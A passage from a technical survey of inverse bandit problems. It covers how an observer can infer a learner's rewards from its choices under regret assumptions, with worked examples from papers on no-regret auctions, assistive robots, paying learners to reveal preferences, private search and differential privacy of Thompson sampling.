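Regret adds up each arm's gap times its pull count, and the observer can see the pull counts. If the observer knows only that regret over the whole game is at most R, then

Σ_i Δ_i · n_i ≤ R,

so no arm's gap can exceed R/n_i. In the running example, a UCB learner with α = 0 pulls arm 2 about 656 times in a million rounds and has a regret of 131. An observer who knew that regret was at most 131 could conclude that arm 2 is worse than arm 1 by at most 0.2. Arm 2 might also be the better arm, but only by 131/999,344, or about 0.0001.

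The inequality gives no lower limit on the gap. If the arms were equally good, every sequence of choices would have zero regret, so a gap of zero fits any record. For an arm that the learner never pulls, the only upper limit is the range of possible rewards.

### Measuring the error over a whole game

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no cleverer method can do much better with low regret alone. Their observer estimates the reward of every arm in every round, and they add up the errors over the game. Rewards are free of noise, so the learner knows an arm's reward after one pull. They measure the error in several ways:

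- The best-response distance is the reward lost by someone who always pulls the arm with the highest estimate.
- The KL measure converts the estimated rewards into choice probabilities proportional to exp(β × reward), where β is a positive constant, and takes their KL divergence from the probabilities that the true rewards would give.
- The reward distance compares the estimates with the true rewards directly, for example by taking the largest error for any arm.

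The best-response distance is the least strict measure, because it is zero whenever the observer identifies the right favourite, even if every estimated gap is wrong. A total error of order T means the average error per round does not shrink as T grows.

It makes little difference whether the observer gives an estimate in every round or only at the end. The observer can turn per-round estimates into a final one by averaging them, which does not increase the average reward distance. If the observer has a method for the final round, rerunning it every round multiplies the bound on the total error by at most about log T.

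### Two sets of rewards behind one record

Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that when the learner has low regret, the total reward distance and the total KL measure can both grow in proportion to T, whatever method the observer uses. Their counterexample is a learner that always pulls arm 1. With two arms, this learner has zero regret whether the rewards are (0.5, 0.5) or (1, 0), and the observer sees the same record in both cases. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the midpoint, (0.75, 0.25), which is wrong by 0.25 for each arm in every round.

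The derivation of the KL result from the reward-distance result has a gap, because two sets of rewards can be far apart and still give identical choice probabilities if they differ only by a constant. Applying the argument directly to the probabilities closes the gap. At β = 1, the two sets of rewards used in the argument give arm 1 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.73. No single prediction is close to both, so the total KL divergence is at least about 0.027T in one of the two cases.

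The result holds even if the learner must have low regret for all possible rewards, as most bandit theory requires. Abdel Sadek and colleagues require low regret only for the rewards that the learner actually faces, which allows a learner that always pulls arm 1, even though its regret would be T if the rewards were (0, 1). The stricter requirement excludes that learner but allows one that tries both arms once and then stays with the better one. With noise-free rewards between 0 and 1, this learner's regret is never more than 1. It produces the same record for rewards of (0.6, 0.4) and (1, 0), so the observer's error is still at least 0.2 per round in one of the two cases. With noisy rewards, explore-then-commit on a fixed schedule has the same effect.

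### Why known algorithms are different

Guo and colleagues' estimators are consistent for UCB and elimination learners. This is compatible with the impossibility result because Guo and colleagues design each estimator for a known learning algorithm, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues fix the estimator and then look for a low-regret learner for which it fails. An observer can rule out the learner that tries each arm once if they know the algorithm is UCB, but not if they know only the regret bound.

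Using the wrong algorithm's formula can give an estimate that looks reasonable. An explore-then-commit learner might pull arm 2 about 5,000 times in a million rounds. If the observer mistook it for a UCB learner with α = 0 and put the final pull counts into the UCB formula, the estimated gap would be 0.069, whatever the true gap.

Even when the observer knows the algorithm, the total error may grow only slightly more slowly than T. For a UCB learner with α = 0, the observer's error shrinks like 1/√log T, so the total over T rounds is of order T/√log T. The game would have to be very long for the total error to be noticeably different from that for a learner whose gaps are impossible to estimate.

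### Naming the best arm

If the observer only wants to know which arm is best, low regret is enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues have the observer assign a reward of 1 to the arm that the learner chose in the previous round and 0 to all the others. If the learner's regret is at most f(T), the total best-response distance is at most

1 + f(T).

Someone who follows these predictions copies the learner one round late and so repeats each of its mistakes once. The extra 1 covers the first round, when there is nothing to copy and the guess may be wrong by the full range of rewards.

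Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not settle how well their results extend to noisy rewards. This result extends directly, because the argument uses only the mean reward of each chosen arm. With noisy rewards, f(T) becomes a bound on expected regret.

Without knowing the learning algorithm, the observer can also wait until the end and name the most-pulled arm. With K arms, that arm has at least T/K pulls, so its gap is at most K·R/T. For a UCB learner with α = 0 in the running example, this bound is 2 × 131/1,000,000, or about 0.0003.

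This reverses the trade-off between the learner's regret and the observer's error. The table uses the three UCB learners from the earlier comparison, each playing a million rounds with a gap of 0.2.

| α | Regret | Limit on the average loss from copying the learner | Standard error of arm 2's average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 131 | 0.00013 | 0.019 |
| 0.15 | 421 | 0.00042 | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 1,053 | 0.00105 | 0.0068 |

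An observer who wants to estimate arm 2's reward should prefer the learner with α = 0.25, which explores the most. This applies to a film service that has to predict how much a user would dislike the alternatives. An observer who wants to copy good choices, such as a film service that only has to recommend a genre, should prefer the learner with α = 0.

Less exploration helps an observer who copies the learner only as long as the learner's regret stays low. If the learner stopped pulling arm 1 after a few unlucky payouts and pulled arm 2 for the rest of the game, its regret would be about 200,000, and an observer who copied it would lose about as much.

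### Learners with Boltzmann choice probabilities

To estimate all the rewards, the observer needs some assumption about how often the learner chooses worse arms. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second learner chooses arm a with probability

p(a) = exp(β·R̂(a)) / Σ_b exp(β·R̂(b)),

where R̂ is its current estimate of the rewards and β, the rationality parameter, is fixed. A larger β makes worse choices rarer. They assume that the learner's estimates improve: if one adds up its largest error in each round, the total after T rounds is at most f(T), which grows more slowly than T.

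The observer uses what they call the averaging strategy. It treats the share of past rounds in which the learner chose each arm as an estimate of p(a), then works back to the rewards. With two arms, this gives

estimated gap = (1/β) · log(share of arm 1 / share of arm 2).

Suppose β = 5 and the learner chooses arm 1 in 731 of 1,000 rounds. The estimated gap is log(731/269)/5, or 0.20. The observer also needs to know the sum of the rewards to turn the gap into rewards, just as Guo and colleagues' observer needs μ*. If the sum is 1, the estimates are 0.6 and 0.4.

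The observer must know β as well, because the choices determine only the product of β and the gap.

The guarantee applies once the learner has chosen every arm at least once. With probability at least 1 − ε, the largest error for any arm in round t is at most

(2/(βκ_t)) · √( 2 log(2K(T − 1)/ε) / (t − 1) ) + (1/κ_t) · f(t − 1)/(t − 1),

for all such rounds at once. Here κ_t is the probability of the least likely arm, using either the observed shares or the true rewards, whichever gives the smaller value. The proof splits the error into two parts. The first term covers the luck of the draw, since observed shares differ from the probabilities behind them. The second covers the learner's own mistakes, because its early choices followed poor estimates and still count in the average. Dividing by κ_t allows for the logarithm, which magnifies errors in small probabilities. If f(T) is of order √T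 and κ_t does not shrink, the total error over the game is of order √(T log T), so the average error per round tends to zero.

With many arms, the learner may take a long time to try them all, and the guarantee doesn't cover the errors made before then. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that this could make the guarantee much less useful.

### The price of a fixed β

A Boltzmann learner with a fixed β never stops choosing worse arms, even after it has learned all the rewards exactly. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to T, so it is not a no-regret learner. The next table assumes the learner already knows the rewards, 0.6 and 0.4, and plays a million rounds.

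| β | Probability of arm 2 | Regret | Standard error of the estimated gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 90,000 | 0.0020 |
| 5 | 0.27 | 53,800 | 0.00045 |
| 12 | 0.083 | 16,600 | 0.00030 |
| 20 | 0.018 | 3,600 | 0.00038 |
| 50 | 0.000045 | 9 | 0.0030 |

The observer does best at an intermediate value of β. When β is very small, the learner chooses almost at random, so its choices hardly depend on the gap. When β is very large, the learner almost never chooses arm 2.

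In the last row, about 45 pulls of arm 2 give a standard error of only 0.003, which is below Guo and colleagues' lower bound of 0.009 for 45 pulls. The two are consistent because the bound covers learners that must estimate rewards from noisy payouts, while the table assumes a learner that already knows them. After 45 noisy payouts, a real learner's estimate of arm 2 would have a standard error of about 0.07, and the observer's estimate would include that error. The assumption that the learner's estimates converge is therefore a strong one. It is reasonable when a single pull reveals an arm's reward, as in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model, but with noisy payouts and a large β, convergence takes a great many rounds.

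The learner could lower its regret by raising β over time. It would then rarely pull worse arms, and κ_t would shrink, which would weaken the guarantee.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also conjecture that, for the fixed-β learner, some method keeps the total KL measure to order β√(KT), and that a similar bound holds for problems where actions affect the next state. For fixed rewards and f(T) of order √T, the steps of their proof already limit the total to about (log T)², because the KL divergence depends on the square of the error in the probabilities. Unlike the conjectured bound, however, this limit gets worse as the probability of the least likely arm falls.

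They add that a bound g(T) on the total KL measure would imply a bound of the same order on the best-response distance, but their proof supports only a weaker bound of order √(T·g(T)). If g(T) is of order √T, the weaker bound is of order T^(3/4), which still grows more slowly than T.

### Discarding the early rounds

In a contextual bandit, unlike the games considered so far, the arms change from round to round, which makes a competent learner's late choices much more informative. Suppose rewards are linear, as in the previous section, with two unknown weights θ = (θ_1, θ_2). An expert learner offered (1, 0) and (0, 1) picks (1, 0), so θ_1 is at least θ_2. Offered (0.4, 0) and (0, 1), it picks (0, 1), so θ_2 is at least 0.4·θ_1. These two choices put the ratio θ_2/θ_1 between 0.4 and 1, and more varied options would narrow the range.

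Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, use this to design an observer that ignores exploration. Their method, suffix imitation, discards the first B rounds (the burn-in) and finds the vector θ̃ whose highest-scoring option matches the learner's choice in as many of the remaining T − B rounds as possible. The goal is a good decision rule, so they measure the average reward lost by following θ̃ when new options arrive.

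Kong and colleagues' main assumption is that after the burn-in the learner chooses the wrong option with probability at most η, which is below one half, whatever options it faces. Imitation then works because a rule that picks a wrong option disagrees with the learner more often than the best rule does. For example, if η is 10 per cent, the best rule disagrees with the learner in at most 10 per cent of rounds with the same options, while a rule that picks a wrong option in those rounds disagrees in at least 90 per cent. They also assume that the sets of options are drawn independently from one distribution.

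With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss is at most

(C/(1 − 2η)) · √( (d·log K·log(T − B) + log(1/δ)) / (T − B) ),

where d is the dimension of θ, K is the number of options and C is a constant. A longer burn-in lowers η, because the learner has had more time to improve, but it leaves fewer rounds to imitate. Statisticians call this a trade-off between bias and variance. Suppose that T = 10,000 and that the learner's error rate is 40 per cent after 1,000 rounds, 10 per cent after 4,000 and 5 per cent after 9,000. Ignoring the logarithms, the bound is then proportional to 0.053, 0.016 and 0.035 for these three burn-ins, so the middle one is best.

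In long games the exact length of the burn-in matters little. If the learner's regret is of order √T and the best option always beats the others by at least a fixed margin, any burn-in of length T^a with 0 < a < 1 gives an average loss of order √(d·log K/T), up to logarithmic factors. This is the 1/√N rate in the paper's notation, where N is the number of rounds, and it matches the usual guarantee for the average regret of a learner that sees the rewards.

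Low regret does not by itself imply the assumption about η, although Kong and colleagues describe the assumption as a direct consequence. Low regret limits the number of mistakes over the whole game, but a learner can still explore at random in rounds 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on, or make frequent mistakes with an unusual set of options. Kong and colleagues avoid the first problem by assuming that the error rate never rises.

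Their experiments used two linear bandit learners, one based on UCB and one on Thompson sampling, with 200 options in 50 dimensions and 10,000 rounds. Without a burn-in, the observer estimated the direction of θ less accurately than the learner did. With the best burn-in, it did about as well as the learner. But they found the best burn-in by comparing the results with the true θ, which a real observer would not know. A fixed burn-in of T^0.9 rounds, about 4,000 of the 10,000, did poorly in short games and approached the best burn-in in longer ones. The simulated options came from a continuous distribution, so the best option sometimes beat the next by a tiny amount. The method evidently works even without the fixed margin that the theorem requires.

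They also checked whether the learner's choices became more predictable over time. Prediction accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher in the last 30 per cent of the game than in the first 30 per cent. This check is useful to an observer who can't see the best option, but a learner that had settled on bad choices would be just as predictable.

The observer learns only the direction of θ, not the size of the rewards, and discards the exploratory rounds that Guo and colleagues use to estimate that size.

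### Sets of values instead of a single estimate

An observer who assumes only that the learner has low regret can report every value that fits the record. For a bandit, these are the rewards that satisfy Σ Δ_i·n_i ≤ R. This set always includes equal rewards for all arms, which is an uninformative answer. In an auction, the prices can rule out such answers.

Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, study advertisers who bid for positions next to search results. An advertiser has a fixed value v for each click, which the analyst cannot see. The analyst can see the bids and the rules of the auction, and can calculate how many clicks any other bid would have won and at what cost. If the advertiser's average regret per auction is at most ε, then for every alternative bid b,

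v·ΔP(b) ≤ ΔC(b) + ε,

where ΔP(b) and ΔC(b) are the changes in the average number of clicks and the average cost from always bidding b instead.

For example, suppose an advertiser gets 0.10 clicks per auction at a cost of 3 cents. A higher bid would have won 0.15 clicks for 6 cents, and a lower bid 0.05 clicks for 1 cent. If the advertiser has no regret, the extra 0.05 clicks from the higher bid were worth at most the extra 3 cents, so v is at most 60 cents. The lower bid would have lost 0.05 clicks and saved 2 cents, so those clicks were worth at least 2 cents and v is at least 40 cents. Allowing for an average regret of 0.2 cents widens the range to between 36 and 64 cents, and a regret of 0.5 cents widens it to between 30 and 70 cents.

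Low regret gives both a lower and an upper limit here because the costs are in known units and only one number is unknown. In the bandit, the observer would have to infer the reward of every arm without a known price for comparison.

Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs (v, ε) that satisfy these inequalities the rationalizable set. Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid in the example had cost only 4.5 cents, zero regret would require v to be at most 30 cents and at least 40 cents. The smallest regret that any value can satisfy is then 0.25 cents, and that value is 35 cents. The analyst can use 35 cents as a single estimate, but an advertiser with a regret above 0.25 cents could have a different value.

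They applied a version of this estimate to one week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts, chosen because they changed their bids often. Advertisers typically bid about 60 per cent of their estimated value. In each account, almost 30 per cent of the advertisements were consistent with practically no regret. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40 per cent of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which suggests that the bidding software was still learning. These results assume that the values stayed constant during the week.

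Records from several learners can narrow the set further. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, assume that each demonstrator falls short of optimal performance by at most a stated amount, and keep only the reward functions that fit all the demonstrators. In a three-armed bandit where arm 1 is known to be best, one learner might pull arm 2 in 10 per cent of rounds and never pull arm 3. If its average regret is at most 0.02, the gap of arm 2 is at most 0.2, but its record does not constrain the gap of arm 3. A second learner that pulls arm 3 in 10 per cent of rounds, with an average regret of at most 0.04, limits that gap to 0.4. Kim and colleagues prove that adding demonstrators never enlarges the set, and that the set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give even if no demonstrator is close to optimal.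 The set still contains the constant reward function, so they need additional rules to pick a useful one.

Inference is also easier in the advertisers' case because the analyst knows what every other bid would have achieved. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, notes that when the analyst sees only the results of the actions taken, similar inference is possible only if the learner explores enough and the analyst knows its exploration probabilities. He describes how a regulator could test whether a seller's pricing algorithm has low regret without seeing the algorithm's code or the seller's costs. The test needs a number of rounds inversely proportional to the square of the smallest probability with which the seller tries any price, so halving that probability quadruples the data required.

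## Learners and observers who respond to each other

So far, the observer has only watched the learner, and the learner has ignored the observer. But the learner's choices can reveal more or less if the observer can intervene in the game, or if the learner tries to inform the observer or hide information.

### A robot that acts on a person's suggestions

In the assistive multi-armed bandit of Chan and colleagues, the learner is a person and the observer is a robot that tries to maximise the person's reward. In each round the person suggests an arm, and the robot pulls that arm or a different one. The person then sees which arm the robot pulled and the reward it gave. The robot never sees the rewards, only the earlier suggestions and pulls. Regret depends on the arms the robot pulls.

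A robot can easily help a person who knows the best arm but often slips, by pulling the arm that the person has suggested most often. In the running example, with means of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the person suggests arm 2 in a random 10 per cent of rounds and arm 1 in the rest. Alone, they would lose 20,000 units over a million rounds. With this robot, Chan and colleagues' bound limits the expected loss to 0.5 units, however long the game lasts. No robot can guarantee this for a person who is still learning, because the robot has no more information about the arms than someone who sees every reward. The usual minimum regret of order log T therefore still applies.

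The same robot can do lasting harm to a learner. Chan and colleagues consider a person who chooses between a familiar arm and an unfamiliar one and always suggests whichever looks better so far. Suppose the familiar arm is worth 0.5 units per pull, and the unfamiliar one gives one unit with probability 0.6. If the unfamiliar arm gives nothing at first, the person starts suggesting the familiar arm, and the robot soon follows. Nobody pulls the unfamiliar arm again, so the person never discovers that it is better and loses an average of 0.1 units in every later round. If the person starts with the unfamiliar arm, the chance of this happening is at least 16 per cent.

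A robot that explores on the person's behalf avoids this trap. It pulls each arm on a fixed schedule that becomes sparser but never stops, and otherwise pulls the arm that the person has suggested most often. The average regret per round then tends to zero for anyone who suggests the arm with the highest average reward more often than any other. The scheduled pulls help the robot because the person's later suggestions reflect what the person learned from those pulls.

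### Poor learners who make good partners

The learner that stays on an arm after a reward of one and switches after a zero follows a rule called win-stay-lose-shift, and each of its choices reveals the previous reward. A person who follows this rule without help has a regret of about 80,000 over a million rounds of the running example. But a robot that reads this person's suggestions can run any bandit algorithm as if it saw the rewards itself, and with UCB at α = 0 the pair's regret would be about 131. Chan and colleagues prove that, when rewards are zero or one, a robot helping this person can match the lowest achievable regret of any bandit learner.

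The person who learns best alone is therefore not always the robot's best partner. An excellent learner loses nothing in principle by working with the robot, since it can copy every suggestion. But a very poor learner can do equally well with the robot's help, and better than a fairly good learner whose suggestions reveal less.

Chan and colleagues tested this with simulated people in 50-round games with four arms. They drew each arm's probability of giving a reward uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot was a neural network with a memory of earlier rounds. They trained it by trial and error with one simulated person at a time. The table shows how much each robot changed the total reward, compared with the person playing alone.

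| Simulated person | Robot trained with this person | Robot trained with an epsilon-greedy person | Robot trained to assume that the person knows the rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +1.28 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −1.50 |

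The upper credible limit is a noisy variant of UCB used to model human choice. The Gittins index is the optimal rule for an endless game in which later rewards count for less. With the right robot, the win-stay-lose-shift person had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help. The Gittins person did slightly worse with help than alone, which Chan and colleagues attribute to imperfect training of the robot.

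The Thompson sampler gained little, probably because its suggestions are partly random. Across 12 variants of these rules, the team's regret was lower when the person's first five choices contained more information about which arm was best (correlation −0.82). Less random versions of the same rule were generally easier to help.

The last column of the table shows the results when the robot mistakes a learner for an expert. Four of the five simulated people would have done better without that robot. The same mistake also makes passive inference less accurate. After five choices by an epsilon-greedy, Thompson or upper-credible-limit learner, an observer who assumed that the person already knew the rewards had a worse estimate of the arms than an observer with no data.

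Signalling loses the person no reward in these games, because the robot can learn from a suggestion without following it. Chan and colleagues also tried games in which the person's choices take effect, so a signal can waste a pull. Win-stay-lose-shift was less attractive in those games. In one of them, the robot decided each round whether to act or to let the person act. It learned to try the arms itself first, so that the person could see the rewards, then to watch what the person chose, and finally to pull the arm it judged best.

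Lawrence Chan, the paper's first author, later reviewed it in *Summarizing and reviewing my earliest ML research paper*. Chan regards the trap for the greedy learner as the main result and still thinks the core idea is good. The paper had called it surprising that informative people can make better partners than good learners, but Chan now finds this "pretty obvious". Chan also worries that the setting is too simple to be interesting. Training a neural network on simulated people avoids the question of how to build human learning into a practical algorithm, and Chan thinks a small test with real human data would have made the paper much stronger.

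At least one later paper gives the robot more information. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (2021) lets it observe which class of reward each pull produces, so it has to learn how much the person values each class.

### Paying the learner to reveal its preferences

An observer with money to spend can learn about rewards by changing them. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, study an observer who adds payments to what the learner earns. With a single learner, each round runs as follows:

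1. The observer sets a payment for each action.
2. The learner chooses an action, or a probability for each action, without seeing the payments.
3. The observer sees this choice, and the learner receives the action's own value plus the payment.

The observer knows only that the learner's regret, including payments, stays below C√T for some constant C, whatever the payments are, and doesn't know the values or the learning algorithm.

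Zhang and colleagues explain why an observer can't infer a learner's preferences by raising the payment for arm 2 until the learner switches to it. A learner reacts to its whole history, so old payments still influence its choices. It may also have done so well earlier that it can choose badly for many rounds without exceeding its regret limit, and the observer learns nothing about its preferences from those rounds.

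The solution is to lower the payment for whichever action the learner chooses and raise the payments for the others, in small steps. Suppose two actions are worth 0.6 and 0.4, each payment starts at 1, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. Each time the learner picks action 1, its payment falls by about 0.007 and that of action 2 rises by the same amount. After about 14 such rounds the payments are 0.9 and 1.1, so both actions are worth 1.5 in total. If the learner kept choosing action 1, action 2 would become the better choice and regret would build up. If it switched, the payments would move back. The average payments therefore settle near 0.9 and 1.1, and their difference gives the gap of 0.2 between the actions' values. The overall level of the values remains unknown, as it does for a passive observer.

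Zhang and colleagues prove that, with m actions, this method estimates the differences to within ε after a number of rounds of order

(m³ + C²m²)/ε².

Halving the error takes four times as many rounds, whereas a passive observer of a UCB learner with α = 0 would have to raise the number of rounds to the fourth power to do the same. No method can guarantee an error below C/(2√T), because a learner could act as if its values were slightly different and still stay within its allowed regret.

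Payments remove the assumption that the observer cannot affect what the learner earns. They cancel the difference between the arms, so even a good learner ends up choosing both about equally often, at no loss. With noisy rewards, the passive lower bound would still hold for the larger pull count, because the payments depend only on past choices and therefore cancel in the proof together with the learner's rule. Over a million rounds, the floor on the error would fall from 0.0024 for the UCB learner to about 0.00009. This floor does not arise in Zhang and colleagues' model, where the values are fixed and have no noise.

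Payments also get around the finding that low regret alone does not reveal the gaps. The counterexample was a learner that always picks arm 1. Once payments make arm 2 more lucrative, that learner's regret grows in proportion to T, so it no longer counts as a low-regret learner. The guarantee therefore requires more of the learner than most bandit theory does. It covers algorithms designed for rewards that change unpredictably, but UCB and elimination assume fixed means and may not meet the requirement.

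In the example, the observer pays about one unit per round, more than either action is worth. But only the difference between the payments matters, so the observer could pay nothing for action 1 and 0.2 for action 2. That would cost about 0.1 units per round, or 1,000 over the game.

When there are several learners, each one's reward may depend on the others' actions. The observer then tells all but one of them which action to take, pays them to obey, and measures the remaining learner's values as before. The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of the number of possible combinations of actions. Zhang and colleagues then use the estimates to steer the learners towards outcomes that the observer prefers.

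### Hiding the answer from an eavesdropper

A learner may not want its choices to be informative. Tsitsiklis, Xu and Xu (2018), in *Private Sequential Learning*, give the example of a firm that surveys customers to find the best price for a new product. A competitor can find out which prices the firm asked about, though not how customers answered, and may work out the best price before the launch.

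In their model, the learner searches for an unknown number between 0 and 1. In each query, the learner picks a value and finds out whether the unknown number is at least that large. The adversary knows the learner's strategy and sees the queries but not the answers. The learner wants to locate the number to within ε/2, and the adversary wants to locate it less precisely, to within δ/2. A strategy has privacy level L if at least L intervals of length δ are needed to cover the values the adversary cannot rule out. In the worst case, the adversary then succeeds with probability at most 1/L.

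The fastest search is bisection, which halves the remaining interval with each query and needs log₂(1/ε) queries. But an observer can estimate the number from the last query, which is always close to it. The learner can instead query a fixed grid of points spaced ε apart. Like exploration on a fixed schedule, this reveals nothing, but it needs about 1/ε queries. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes the aim as a balance between adaptive queries and deliberate obfuscation.

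Tsitsiklis and colleagues show that privacy can be surprisingly cheap. Their strategy starts with L evenly spaced guesses. Each guess consists of two queries ε apart, so if the number lies between them, the learner has found it. The learner then runs a bisection in one of the gaps between guesses. If no guess was right, this is a real search in the gap that contains the number. If a guess was right, it is a fake search in a random gap, with coin tosses in place of answers. The queries look the same in both cases, so the adversary can never rule out any of the guesses. The total is

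log₂(1/(Lε)) + 2L

queries, at most 2L more than bisection alone. When δ = 1/L, no strategy with the same privacy level can save more than four queries.

The table compares the strategies for ε = 1/1,024, L = 4 and δ = 1/4. The last column assumes that the unknown number is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Strategy | Queries | Adversary's chance, worst case | Adversary's chance, on average |
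|---|---|---|---|
| Bisection | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Guesses, then one real or fake bisection | 16 | 25% | over 99% |
| Bisection copied in all four quarters | 35 | 25% | 25% |
| Fixed grid | 1,023 | 25% | 25% |

The six extra queries of the second strategy add little protection in practice. The four guesses cover only 0.4 per cent of the interval, so the bisection is almost always real, and an adversary who trusts it is almost always right. Tsitsiklis and colleagues acknowledge this weakness when ε is very small. For protection on average, they recommend running identical bisections in all L parts of the interval, which multiplies the number of queries by about L. They report that Xu proved in follow-up work that an increase of this kind is unavoidable.

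### What differential privacy protects

In a medical trial, the sensitive information may be one patient's outcome rather than which treatment is better. Differential privacy, a standard way to protect a single item of data, requires that changing the item has only a small effect on the probability of any output. For a bandit learner, the item is the reward from one round and the output is the whole sequence of choices.

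Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, prove that Thompson sampling with bell-curve beliefs is differentially private without modification if rewards lie between 0 and 1. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2018) had made a similar claim in *On The Differential Privacy of Thompson Sampling With Gaussian Prior*. The random draws that make the learner explore also mask individual rewards. After n pulls of an arm, one reward can shift the learner's estimate by at most 1/(n + 1), while the draw has a standard deviation of 1/√(n + 1), which is at least √(n + 1) times as large.

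Ou and colleagues measure privacy by a number η. Detecting a changed reward from the choices is at least as hard as telling two bell curves apart from a single draw, when their centres are η standard deviations apart. One round of Thompson sampling has η = √(1/2), and T rounds have

η = √(T/2).

If a reward were changed with probability one half, an observer could guess whether it had been changed with at most 64 per cent accuracy after one round. The limit rises to 87 per cent after ten rounds and 99.98 per cent after a hundred. At 100,000 rounds η is about 224, and the guarantee has no practical value. Ou and colleagues give 316 in their experiments section, using a slightly looser formula. These figures are for the worst case, in which the learner has pulled the arm only once, and they note that a calculation for a particular game might show better protection.

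They also offer a modified version that pulls every arm b times before it starts and multiplies the variance of the draws by c, which gives η = √(T/(c(b + 1))). Getting η = 1 over 100,000 rounds requires c(b + 1) = 100,000, for example b = 999 and c = 100. Both changes add regret, but in simulations with five arms, combining intermediate values of b and c led to less regret than using either change alone.

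Even with a small η, an observer would see which arm the learner favours and how often it returns to the others, because the choices are public. The guarantee limits what those choices reveal about a single reward, but an observer estimates an arm's mean from the combined effect of all its rewards. A larger variance also makes the learner pull worse arms more often, which reduces the lower bound on the error in estimating their means. It may therefore protect each reward better while giving the observer more evidence about the arms.

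### People who are still learning what they want

Chan and colleagues consider a robot that helps someone organise a desk while that person is still trying out arrangements. Such an assistant influences what the person learns. Suppose a film service always recommends the genre a user has picked most often. A user who happened to start with two dull documentaries may never see a good one, and the record will look like a settled dislike of documentaries. Occasionally recommending other genres would help the user and make later choices better evidence of taste.

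The assistant also needs some idea of how people learn, but perhaps only a rough one. In the simulations, the robot trained with an epsilon-greedy person helped every learner except the one that was already nearly optimal. Robots trained on some of the other rules could do harm when paired with a person who learned differently. Chan and colleagues call for research into the learning strategies people actually use.

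Discounts could show how strongly a user prefers one genre to another. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee does not require learners to know their own values at the start, so in this respect it fits people who are still forming their tastes. But it does require them to keep their regret low while prices change, and to make many choices. With two options, C = 1 and an error of 0.1, the formula gives 1,200 rounds times an unspecified constant, and few people choose between the same two things that often.

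People may also have reasons to hide what they want. Tsitsiklis and colleagues describe a shopper who browses an online store to find the right size of a product, while the store sees each item viewed but not the shopper's opinion of it. A shopper who fears that the store will exploit this information can browse decoys, but an assistant that mistakes the decoys for honest exploration will recommend the wrong size. Differential privacy for single rewards would not remove the reason to hide, because it could conceal how much a user enjoyed one film, but the service could still learn that the user likes thrillers.
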